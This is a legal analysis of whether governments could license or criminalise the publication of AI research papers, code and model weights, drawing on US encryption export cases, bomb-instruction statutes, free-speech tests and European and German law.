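Daniel Bernstein designed a cipher called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The export rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which reduce a piece of data to a short code from which nobody can recover the original. Bernstein thought this absurd, and meant Snuffle to show that a hash function could easily form the core of a cipher. He asked the State Department whether he could publish a mathematical paper, less than four pages of source code, and instructions in English that restated the code. The department told him that he needed a licence for all three. It conceded that the paper did not need one only after he sued in February 1995.

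In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel was the first judge to rule that source code counts as speech. She later held the State Department's rules unconstitutional, and then the Commerce Department's. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, and lost in May 1999 by two votes to one.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. A computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code. The government argued that code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can control a machine without telling the user anything. Fletcher answered that a little "direct functionality" could not cancel the constitutional protection of speech. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that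 this should not give officials the power to license talking.

The government never claimed that Snuffle met the test from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires direct and immediate harm to the nation. It defended the rules as ordinary regulation of a product. Fletcher thought that controlling encryption products was very different from obstructing scientific ideas, and that the rules were deliberately slowing "the flourishing science of cryptography". Supporters of a ban on AI research want to slow the science, so they would have to admit to the same purpose. They would therefore probably need to make the national-security argument that the government did not make.

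Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He regarded encryption code as a building tool that most people want to use rather than discuss, so he would not have let Bernstein challenge the whole licensing scheme. But he accepted that Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling in September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the case returned to Patel, who ended it in July 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing, the legal stake a person needs to sue. The 1999 opinion is not binding precedent, though lawyers still cite it.

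### The safeguards a licensing scheme needs

Fletcher did not rule out every licence. She relied on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state law requiring cinema owners to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the system gave cinema owners too little protection against delay and error.

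A censorship scheme can satisfy the *Freedman* rule only if it has three safeguards:

- officials can hold up the speech only for a short, fixed period;
- a court can review the decision quickly;
- the censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the law allows the suppression.

The encryption rules failed the requirements for time limits and court review. Officials had 90 days to decide an application, but they could refer it to the President, who had no deadline. The rules required decisions on internal appeals only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. The standard was also very loose, since officials only had to judge whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. Fletcher did not decide whether the government also had to start the court case itself, because the rules had already failed the other two requirements.

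A legislature could design a licensing system for AI papers with these safeguards, for instance by giving officials two weeks to object and then requiring them to persuade a judge. Courts could still strike the system down, because the safeguards only govern procedure, and the state would still need a lawful ground for censoring papers. Maryland had such a ground because it could ban obscene films, but courts have never recognised a similar category of unprotected science.

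Other proposals fall far short of the *Freedman* standard. The order in section 26 of ControlAI's draft British bill needs no judge's approval and has no time limit, though American rules on speech would not bind a British court. The current US export statute, from 2018, still exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. If the department used it to license AI papers, the scheme would have one of the defects that Fletcher found in 1999.

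### Weighing what the code does

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland who taught a course on computers and the law, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were on its control list. He could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, but he would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code.

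In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, took his side on the main question. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. Courts consider what the code can do when they decide whether the government may restrict it. The government must show that the harm is real and "not merely conjectural", and that the restriction will reduce it directly and materially. Martin accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but found that the evidence did not settle whether it did in this case. The court sent the case back for a judge to consider the loosened rules.

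Martin's test is much harder for the government to meet than Richey's, although both are forms of the same lenient standard. Richey took the President's word about the danger, while Martin wanted evidence. For the example paper, the government would have to show that suppressing this code would slow a dangerous project. That would be difficult if the text remained available or a foreign group was about to publish a similar method.

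The next important ruling went against Eric Corley, who published *2600*, a magazine for hackers, and had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that had led Felten's team to withdraw its paper on music protection. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with one another in source code and even in object code. It still upheld the ban on posting DeCSS because the ban targeted the program's ability to make a computer unlock a film, which the court did not consider speech.

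Corley had no licence to apply for, because Congress had banned such tools outright and left disputes to the courts. The safeguards in *Freedman* therefore gave him little help. A law that banned posting training code above some level of efficiency might be easier to defend in court than one that made researchers ask permission.

The same Act can also lead to prosecution. In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he spoke at a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. The charges concerned a program his employer sold for removing restrictions from electronic books, rather than his talk. Prosecutors later dropped the case against him, and a jury acquitted the company.

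### Gun files and the newest test

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let people make guns on 3D printers. In 2013 the State Department told it to take down the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol, until officials had decided whether the files needed a licence under the Munitions List. The company sued, lost an early appeal in 2016 and settled with the government in 2018 on terms that would have let it publish. Several states sued to block the settlement.

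In November 2018, New Jersey also made it a crime to give an unlicensed person digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. Defense Distributed challenged the law, but on 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously rejected the challenge.

Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but held that courts must not assume it does. Anyone seeking protection must show that a particular use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what it communicates to them. Purely functional code gets no protection. She rejected Martin's comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. She preferred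 to compare code with a navigation chart, which courts have treated as a product even though it conveys information.

The company lost largely because it did not explain in its complaint what its files were or how people used them, and it turned down a chance to add those details. So the Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech.

Krause also rejected the argument that New Jersey's law was too vague. The law applied to particular kinds of file with one use, making a printer produce a gun, and a jury could decide whether a file had that use. MIRI's revised agreement would be harder to defend against this argument because it restricts research that would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed for training, and a jury has no fixed standard for what counts as dramatic.

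Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", arguing that the appeal courts now disagree. New Jersey chose not to respond, but the justices requested a response on 24 September, which suggests that at least one of them was interested. The state filed its brief on 25 November. According to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), the justices had not announced by early December whether they would hear the case. For now, a researcher in Ohio can rely on the rule that source code is speech, but one in Pennsylvania has to prove that their code is speech.

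### Export control today

Current export rules do not restrict most open research. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, unclassified technology and software are outside export control once they are published, meaning made available to the public without limits on further sharing. Posting a file on an open website counts as publication. Authors may also send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, journals or conferences if they intend to publish it.

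The results of fundamental research are also exempt from the regulations, even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish them. The regulations define such research much as Directive 189 does, leaving out work that researchers have agreed to keep secret for commercial or security reasons. The example paper qualifies for both exemptions.

These exclusions have exceptions. Authors who post source code for non-standard encryption must still notify the government. Since 2020, people have needed a licence to post gun files that are ready for a 3D printer. The exclusions are regulations, so the Commerce Department could add an exception for AI training methods without new legislation. Researchers would then bring cases much like Bernstein's.

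The department has already tried to control one product of AI research, the weights of trained models. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can run it. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule was the most ambitious American control on AI weights, but it did not apply to weights that a developer had published, so developers would have remained free to publish them. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

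### Punishment for sharing research

A professor has gone to prison for violating export law, though not for publishing. John Reece Roth, an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project that used plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the airflow over drones. He let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with restricted data. In 2006 he also took project material on a trip to China, although the university's export-control officer had warned him about it. A jury convicted him in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and illegal exports, and a judge sentenced him to four years.

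Roth could not rely on the freedom to publish, because the data came from a restricted military contract and had never been made public. The Sixth Circuit upheld his convictions in 2011, holding that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data were on the Munitions List. The university group in the example accepted no restrictions, so its foreign students could work on the method freely under the present rules. If the government made such methods secret, a supervisor who discussed them with a foreign student could be prosecuted as Roth was.

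Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed something closer to that in January 2025. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban trade in AI technology with China, joint AI research with certain Chinese organisations, and American investment in Chinese AI. People who broke the ban wilfully could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is not known to have reached a vote.

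The effect of Hawley's bill on a published paper would depend on what counts as an export. Under the 1996 encryption rules, posting a program where foreigners could read it counted. If courts read the bill the same way, an American could commit a crime by posting a training method on any website open to readers in China. If they followed today's exclusion for published work, publishing the paper would be lawful, but an American who wrote it with a colleague at a banned Chinese institution could still be guilty because of the collaboration.

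### The example paper's text, code and weights

A paper's prose has the strongest protection. Even in the 1990s the government gave up trying to license Bernstein's paper and never controlled Karn's book. Fletcher thought that Bernstein's English instructions were, if anything, closer than his code to the centre of what the First Amendment protects. Officials could leave prose uncontrolled then because they were mainly worried about working products, and turning a printed cipher into a product took some effort. Supporters of a ban on AI research worry about the knowledge itself, and a competent reader with an AI assistant could rebuild the method from the text, so an effective licensing rule would have to cover the prose, which the courts protect most.

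The group's source code is probably speech as well. Under Krause's test, the researchers could show that they released it with a paper, for other researchers, so that readers could check the reported saving. A company that sold the same code as a finished training package would find this harder to prove. Even if the code is speech, under Martin's approach or the one in Corley's case the government could still restrict it because of what it makes a computer do, if it had good enough evidence of danger.

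Suppose the group also posted the weights of its small test models. No American appeals court is known to have decided whether weights are speech. A model's weights are millions or billions of numbers that nobody reads as text, so under Krause's test they look more like a navigation chart than an argument. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein made a similar argument in *Lawfare* in 2024 and concluded that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. Researchers could reply that they study weights to learn how models work, and that the court in Corley's case accepted that even object code can inform a specialist.

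So weights would probably be the easiest part of the paper to license, but also the part least worth licensing, since the models are small and the saving comes from the method. Licensing a leading company's weights would matter more, because a rival who downloads them gets the finished model without paying to train it.

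## Punishing authors after publication: the free-speech tests

A legislature could give up on licences and injunctions and have prosecutors charge researchers whose published papers break a criminal law. The safeguards that defeated the encryption rules would hardly matter then, because they limit what officials can do before publication. Prosecutors would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court has never set a general rule for speech that gives other people the means to commit a crime. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed this out in 2002, and lower courts have treated such speech inconsistently.

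The free-speech analysis depends heavily on how the legislature words the offence. Suppose Congress has banned building a superintelligence and is considering three ways to extend the ban to papers. A listing offence would punish anyone who knowingly publishes research of a kind on an official list, whatever the author's aim. A recklessness offence would punish authors who disregard a serious risk that their paper will help somebody build a superintelligence. An intent offence would punish only authors who publish with the aim of getting a reader to build one.

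### Gravity and improbability

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven leaders of the American Communist Party. The Smith Act of 1940 had made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force, and prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had started a revolution. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for himself and three colleagues, adopted the appeal judge Learned Hand's test, under which a court should weigh the "gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" against the loss of free speech.

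Human extinction is so large a harm that it would dominate this calculation. About eight billion people are alive, so a paper that raised the chance of extinction by one in a million would cause 8,000 deaths on average, and one that raised it by one in a hundred million would cause 80. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so the verdict would depend on which number the prosecution's expert chose. A court applying the *Dennis* formula might uphold even the listing offence.

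The Court later abandoned this approach. In 1957 it confined the Smith Act to people who urge others to act, not merely to believe. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the justices unanimously overturned the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader. A television crew had filmed him at a rally talking of possible "revengeance" against the government, and an Ohio court had sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The justices held that a state may punish a speaker for advocating crime only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. The Court did not formally overrule *Dennis*, but *Brandenburg* has replaced it as the test for advocacy.

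A blogger who urges engineers to defy the ban would therefore be protected, since a reader would need months and a data centre to act on the advice. The example paper doesn't urge anyone to do anything. If *Brandenburg* applied to technical papers, all three offences would fail, because no reader can build a superintelligence immediately.

But courts have often declined to apply the *Brandenburg* test to instructions. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the American law professor Eugene Volokh explains why its imminence requirement suits advocacy better. Someone roused by a speech may cool down or hear a counterargument if there is time. Instructions are useful mainly to people who plan, and a bomb recipe is as dangerous months before an attack as the day before. Volokh found two federal appeals rulings that protected practical advice under *Brandenburg*, one about tax evasion and one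 about running a gang, but several others went the opposite way.

### Speech that forms part of a crime

The First Amendment does not protect speech integral to criminal conduct, so robbers who discuss their plan cannot use free speech as a defense. The leading case is *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which ice peddlers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it stop supplying peddlers outside their union. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing because such a deal would have broken Missouri's law against restraints of trade. The Court did not cite *Giboney* between 1991 and 2005 but has relied on it repeatedly since 2006, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*.

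*United States v. Hansen* (2023) shows how far this exception might extend to a law about facilitation. Helaman Hansen took money from hundreds of noncitizens by falsely promising them citizenship through adult adoption. Prosecutors charged him partly under a law against encouraging or inducing illegal immigration. Hansen argued that the law's wording would cover a grandmother who tells her undocumented grandson to stay. The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, reading it to cover only people who purposely solicit or facilitate specific unlawful acts.

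If Congress banned "facilitating" superintelligence, a court would probably require proof of intent, as the Court did in *Hansen*, and the university group would be innocent because it did not intend to facilitate superintelligence. Congress could prevent that reading by expressly making recklessness enough for guilt. But the government could then no longer rely on *Hansen* to defend the law, because the Court in that case used intent to separate crime from ordinary speech.

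The listing offence fits the exception worst because publishing would itself be the crime, with no other crime for the paper to be part of. The offence could be committed even if nobody built a superintelligence, planned one or read the paper.

### The murder manual

In 1983 Paladin Press, a Colorado publisher, published *Hit Man*, a guide to contract killing. Ten years later James Perry, hired by a woman's former husband, followed many of its instructions when he murdered the woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued Paladin, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Maryland, let the case go to trial. It held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that aids murder in this way. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

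The case would help a prosecutor of AI authors less than it seems to. Paladin had agreed, for the purposes of its legal argument, that it intended to help criminals. Almost no publisher would concede that. The court also acknowledged that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely foresaw or knew that readers could misuse a book. A researcher who published the example paper could rely on that statement.

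The lawsuit did little to suppress the book. Volokh found eight copies online with two quick searches, several posted by people protesting censorship. They did not intend anyone to be murdered, so a law that required intent could not be used against them. If a court convicted someone for publishing an AI paper, others would probably repost it to protest censorship too.

### The federal law on teaching bomb-making

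The closest existing model for an AI offence is section 842(p) of the federal criminal code. Within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senators Dianne Feinstein and Joe Biden proposed a ban on sharing such information. The Senate passed it twice without opposition, but negotiators from the two houses removed it both times, according to the record of the Senate's 1997 debate on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998*. The original wording covered people who knew that criminals would be likely to use the information. After studying the constitutional problems, the Justice Department advised in 1997 that it would be safer to require knowledge of another person's present intention than a prediction about future events.

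Congress passed the narrower version in 1999. It bans teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the person sharing it intends someone to use it for a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

Courts have upheld both versions. Rod Coronado, an activist who had gone to prison for an arson attack on animal-research facilities in Michigan, gave a talk in San Diego in 2003, a day after arsonists destroyed an apartment building there at a cost of about $50 million. When someone in the audience asked about the Michigan fire, Coronado explained how to make the device used in it. Judge Miller (2006), in *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, rejected the argument that the statute was too broad, because it covers only people who intend their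 teaching to help someone commit a violent crime. Miller thought *Brandenburg* did not govern the challenge because Congress had not targeted abstract advocacy. Proving intent was harder, and in 2007 the jury could not agree on a verdict. Coronado later pleaded guilty.

The knowledge version had its first real test on appeal in December 2025. Christopher Arthur sold manuals on explosives and wartime tactics in North Carolina. The FBI began investigating him after it found 14 live pipe bombs, identical to those in his manuals, at a customer's home. The charge concerned a three-hour lesson, not the manuals. An informant told Arthur that he expected federal agents to return to his house and wanted to be ready, and Arthur taught him to fortify it with explosives. A judge sentenced Arthur to 25 years, 20 of them for the lesson. In *United States v. Arthur* (2025), the appeals court upheld the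 statute by two votes to one. Judge Agee reasoned that such a lesson helps a crime as surely as handing over a finished bomb.

Agee's account of what the statute does not cover is more useful to researchers. If someone sends a book on bomb-making to ten people, and one of them later writes back that he plans to use it, the sender has committed no offence, because the sender did not know of the plan when sending the book. Agee also thought the knowledge version most naturally covers help to specified people, not information "just sent out into the ether". A similar law would protect the university group even if an engineer from an outlawed project emailed to thank it for the code. But the group could be guilty if it knowingly answered the engineer's questions about making the method work for that project.

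Judge Gregory, who dissented from Agee, worried that fear of prosecution would deter some lawful teachers. Courts let juries infer knowledge when a defendant deliberately ignores suspicious facts, so a physics lecturer who had received a threatening letter from a student might cancel a class on combustion. Researchers would have a worse version of this problem, since staff from companies that want to build superintelligence might attend any seminar. Gregory also warned that a legislature could defeat the First Amendment if it were allowed to make any speech a crime and then call the speech integral to that crime.

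Breslin (2004), in *Bomb Plans on the Internet*, drew on core free-speech principles to defend broad protection for bomb designs that educate readers.

### Helping a banned group

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the most helpful precedent for supporters of a publishing ban. A Californian group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law. Federal law forbids giving listed organisations training or expert advice. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid even these lessons, because they might free the organisation's resources for violence and make it look more legitimate. The government did not have to show that the teachers wanted to support terrorism or that the lessons would lead to an attack.

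Mark and Scher conclude that a court may treat a speculative future harm as serious enough to justify restricting speech, and that the government needs less proof than it did in the Pentagon Papers case. They were writing about releasing AI models, which they compare with supporting terrorists because either could save a dangerous group resources. Courts still defer to the government on national security. When the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app in January 2025, it cited *Holder* and gave substantial weight to the government's judgment. It also applied a more lenient test than it would to a ban on particular subjects.

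*Holder* probably does not cover ordinary publication, though. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that the law applied only to work done for a listed organisation, under its direction or in coordination with it. The Californian group remained free to write or say what it liked independently. Congress could therefore list illegal AI projects and punish researchers who work with them, including those who teach their staff, but the example paper's authors did not coordinate with anyone.

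### Punishing a publisher for what others do

In 1993 somebody illegally recorded a mobile-phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, one of whom talked of blowing off the front porches of school-board members. A radio host, Frederick Vopper, received the tape through an intermediary and played it on air. Federal law forbade anyone to disclose a call they had reason to know was illegally intercepted. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that Vopper did not have to pay damages, because he had taken no part in the interception and the subject was of public concern. Justice Stevens rejected the government's argument that punishing disclosure would discourage eavesdropping, writing that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it.

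AI researchers would make the same argument. Only a few organisations can afford a training run large enough to build a superintelligence, and a state can punish them directly. A prosecutor would answer that Vopper's broadcast did not help anyone record another call, whereas publishing a cheaper training method helps every later project. The case would help an author most if inspectors could reliably find illegal training runs. If the runs became small enough to hide, the government could argue that punishing builders no longer worked.

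### Strict scrutiny, overbreadth and vagueness

An offence of publishing certain kinds of research restricts speech because of its content. Unless an exception applies, a court will normally use strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. Preventing extinction is a compelling interest if the danger is real, but the government would also have to prove that the banned papers contribute to that danger. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the state could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children.

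Volokh points out that judges use "narrowly tailored" in two incompatible senses. In the stricter sense, a law may not sacrifice much lawful speech to stop harmful uses. The Supreme Court applied this sense in 2002 when it rejected a ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real children. In the more lenient sense, the government may restrict as much speech as it needs to, even if this also restricts lawful speech. Four justices voted to uphold a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of polling stations in 1992 partly because nobody could write a narrower rule that worked. A hospital's interest in the example paper would probably defeat the listing offence under the stricter sense, but under the lenient one the government would argue that it cannot give the method to hospitals and keep it from outlaws.

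*Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by the Washington think tank TechFreedom, argues that the public also has a right to receive information, whatever its origin. It defends what AI systems write, but the argument is at least as strong for a paper by human scientists. TechFreedom also says that most current proposals to regulate AI outputs would fail strict scrutiny.

The government would have trouble showing that a law suppressing papers worked, since the same research might appear abroad and companies could go on using it privately. A prosecutor who proved in court that a method was dangerous would also draw attention to it. Mark and Scher note that officials often avoid prosecuting leaks for a similar reason, because they may have to reveal more secrets in court.

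A defendant can also attack a whole statute as overbroad, even if Congress could have punished that defendant under a narrower one. The defendant must show that the statute's unconstitutional applications are realistic and substantially disproportionate to its lawful ones. A defendant can separately challenge a law as vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide that for themselves. An official list of banned methods could be clear, but a ban on "research that may help somebody build a superintelligence" could not be, because nobody knows how to build one.

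### The three offences compared

| Test | Listing offence | Recklessness offence | Intent offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brandenburg*, if it applies | Fails: no intent or imminence | Fails: no intent or imminence | Fails: no imminence |
| Speech integral to a crime | Poor fit: publishing is the only crime | Doubtful: the author need not mean to help | Good fit: close to aiding or soliciting |
| Strict scrutiny | Fails unless the list is very short | Probably fails, because it deters lawful work | Best chance, if a court applies it at all |
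| Overbreadth | High risk | High risk | Low risk |
| Vagueness | Depends on the list | High risk | Lower risk, if the law defines superintelligence |
| The example paper | Guilty if its method is on the list | Depends on what a jury thinks of the risk | Not guilty |

The intent offence is by far the most likely to survive, since it follows the part of section 842(p) that Judge Miller upheld. It would cover an engineer who leaked a company's method and urged an outlaw group to use it to build a superintelligence, or someone who wrote a manual for training a banned system and asked readers to follow it. It would miss nearly everybody else, including the thousands of researchers whose ordinary papers together make training cheaper, because they do not want a superintelligence or could not be shown to want one. A legislature that passed it could truthfully claim to have made publishing a crime,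 but would barely have slowed the field.

An intent test would carry its own risk, because American prosecutors may use a defendant's opinions as evidence of intent. If two groups published equally useful methods, the police might investigate only the one whose leader had argued online that superintelligence would cure every disease. Researchers who held that view would learn to keep quiet about it. For similar reasons, Volokh doubts that intent is a good dividing line, since juries have to guess at motives and the same text is equally useful to criminals whoever wrote it.

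Defenders of the recklessness offence could cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), about a man who sent hundreds of frightening messages to a singer. The Supreme Court held that a state may punish threats if the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that the words would seem threatening. But threats have little value, while most readers of an efficiency paper have lawful uses for it. In the same opinion, the Court said that incitement requires more than recklessness, because a looser rule would endanger political dissent. A court could apply either standard to research, but the stricter one seems likelier because a recklessness standard would lead cautious authors to withhold a great deal of harmless work.

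A ban on a very short list of topics might also survive a free-speech challenge. Volokh would allow punishment for publishing information with virtually no lawful use, such as other people's passwords. A paper on the distributed training methods that MIRI's revised agreement singles out as designed for evasion would come close to this category, though inspectors would have a lawful reason to read it.

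### Whether extinction justifies looser tests

The ordinary tests assume that society will survive its mistakes. Volokh accepts that free speech may lead to a few extra deaths, in addition to the more than 17,000 homicides a year in the United States around the time he wrote. A country can bear that loss and reconsider its law later, but it could not reconsider after extinction. Waiting until harm is imminent would also be pointless, because a government's last chance to act might pass years before anyone noticed.

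Volokh himself would loosen the rules for extraordinary harms, which he puts at tens of thousands of deaths in one incident. He would let the government forbid people to publish how to make nuclear or biological weapons, even if they worked the information out for themselves. He would not ask judges to estimate how likely an attack was, because he thinks they could not do it usefully. Extinction easily exceeds his threshold. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argues that safety rules, to be effective, must apply well before an AI system causes irreversible harm, and that full constitutional protection for AI outputs would threaten such rules. A supporter of a publishing ban could make the same argument about scientific papers, though Salib was not writing about them.

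People can predict the end of the world from almost any powerful technology. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. If judges considered only the gravity of a harm, Congress could have banned papers on particle physics. *Dennis* shows a similar problem in politics. The justices feared a revolution, while Justice William Douglas, in dissent, called the party's leaders "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas". In a 2026 essay on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Ronald Krotoszynski reviewed the main cases on crimes of speech and found *Dennis* to be the only one in which the speech had no obvious potential to cause serious harm.

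Supporters of a ban can reasonably answer that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, whereas few physicists ever feared the black hole. A court could use that difference by requiring evidence about the kind of harm and how much the research contributes to it. Volokh's weapons examples would meet that requirement easily, because the weapons' effects are known and a design brings a reader much closer to having one. That would be harder for AI papers. Mark and Scher concede that no AI has yet demonstrated destruction on this scale and that courts may have to rule before one does. They find no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

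The evidence about contribution is weaker still, because another team might soon have published the same method. The prospect of extinction therefore better justifies looser tests in a law against building the system than in a law against describing one improvement to it. The balance would change for a result that clearly brought a dangerous system within reach of many people. Volokh's exception could plausibly cover such a paper, and it would need a narrow statute of its own. He warns that even this narrow exception would mean losing some valuable research. In 2001 scientists published a way to make mousepox, a relative of smallpox, resistant to vaccine. The paper helped anyone who wanted a vaccine-resistant smallpox, but it also alerted governments to a threat that existed whether or not they knew about it.

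### Europe's proportionality test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions for reasons including national security and public safety. A restriction must have a clear basis in law, pursue one of the permitted aims and be "necessary in a democratic society". To meet the last requirement, the European Court of Human Rights requires a pressing social need and a proportionate response, though it gives governments considerable latitude on national security. The test has no fixed requirement of intent or imminence, so a European state has a better chance than Congress of defending a listing offence.

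The Strasbourg court has nevertheless protected a scientist with an unpopular result. Hans Ulrich Hertel, a Swiss researcher, helped write a paper suggesting that food from microwave ovens was bad for people's blood. After manufacturers complained, Swiss courts forbade him to repeat the claim. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the Strasbourg court ruled by six votes to three that the ban violated Article 10, noting that it partly censored his work and that he was contributing to a public debate. But Hertel was stating an opinion about a danger, and nobody could build anything dangerous from his paper.

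A British court would probably accept that ControlAI's draft bill pursues a legitimate aim. The clauses on facilitation and recklessness would have more trouble with clarity, since an author has to be able to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, which papers are criminal. The possible life sentence would count against proportionality, as would the rule that being an adjunct to other research is no defence to the intentional offence. The draft requires a minister to consider whether less restrictive measures would be enough before giving an emergency direction to a developer whose system is becoming dangerous. It doesn't require a prosecutor or judge to consider this for an author, though the judge would have to do so under the Convention.

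David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, was prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act, a strict secrecy law, for giving documents to a newspaper. He argued that he was entitled to expose wrongdoing. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that the prosecution was compatible with Article 10, mainly because he could have asked for permission to disclose the material and challenged a refusal in court. ControlAI's draft gives researchers no way to ask for clearance. Adding a clearance process, with a quick appeal to a judge, would improve the bill's chances considerably, though it would bring back a form of licensing.

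Publication elsewhere also matters under Article 10. In 1991 the Strasbourg court ruled on British injunctions that stopped newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoirs. It held that the injunctions were justified at first, but not after the book went on sale in the United States. A British author might similarly argue that punishing publication is pointless if a group in California has already posted the method.

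A British court could not strike down the Act for violating the Convention. It would first try to interpret the offence narrowly enough to comply, and if that proved impossible, it could declare the Act incompatible. Parliament would then decide whether to change the Act, and a convicted author could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights.

German judges have more power, and the German constitution protects science separately from ordinary speech. Article 5(3) of the Basic Law guarantees the freedom of "research and teaching". Legislators may limit ordinary expression through general laws, but they can restrict research only to protect something else of constitutional rank, such as human life, and must balance the two. The Federal Constitutional Court decided in 1973 that the freedom covers spreading results as well as producing them, so a criminal ban on papers would interfere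 with it directly.

Germany's Constitutional Court does not require certainty about a danger before the state acts. In 2010 it upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including rules that affected research, reasoning that legislators had a special duty of care while scientists still disagreed about the long-term effects. A German government could use the same reasoning for superintelligence, but it would have to explain why limits on chips and large training runs were not enough, because the court checks whether a milder measure would work equally well. Even if the government joined MIRI's agreement, the court could strike down a law that carried out the agreement's ban on publishing, because treaties rank below the Basic Law.
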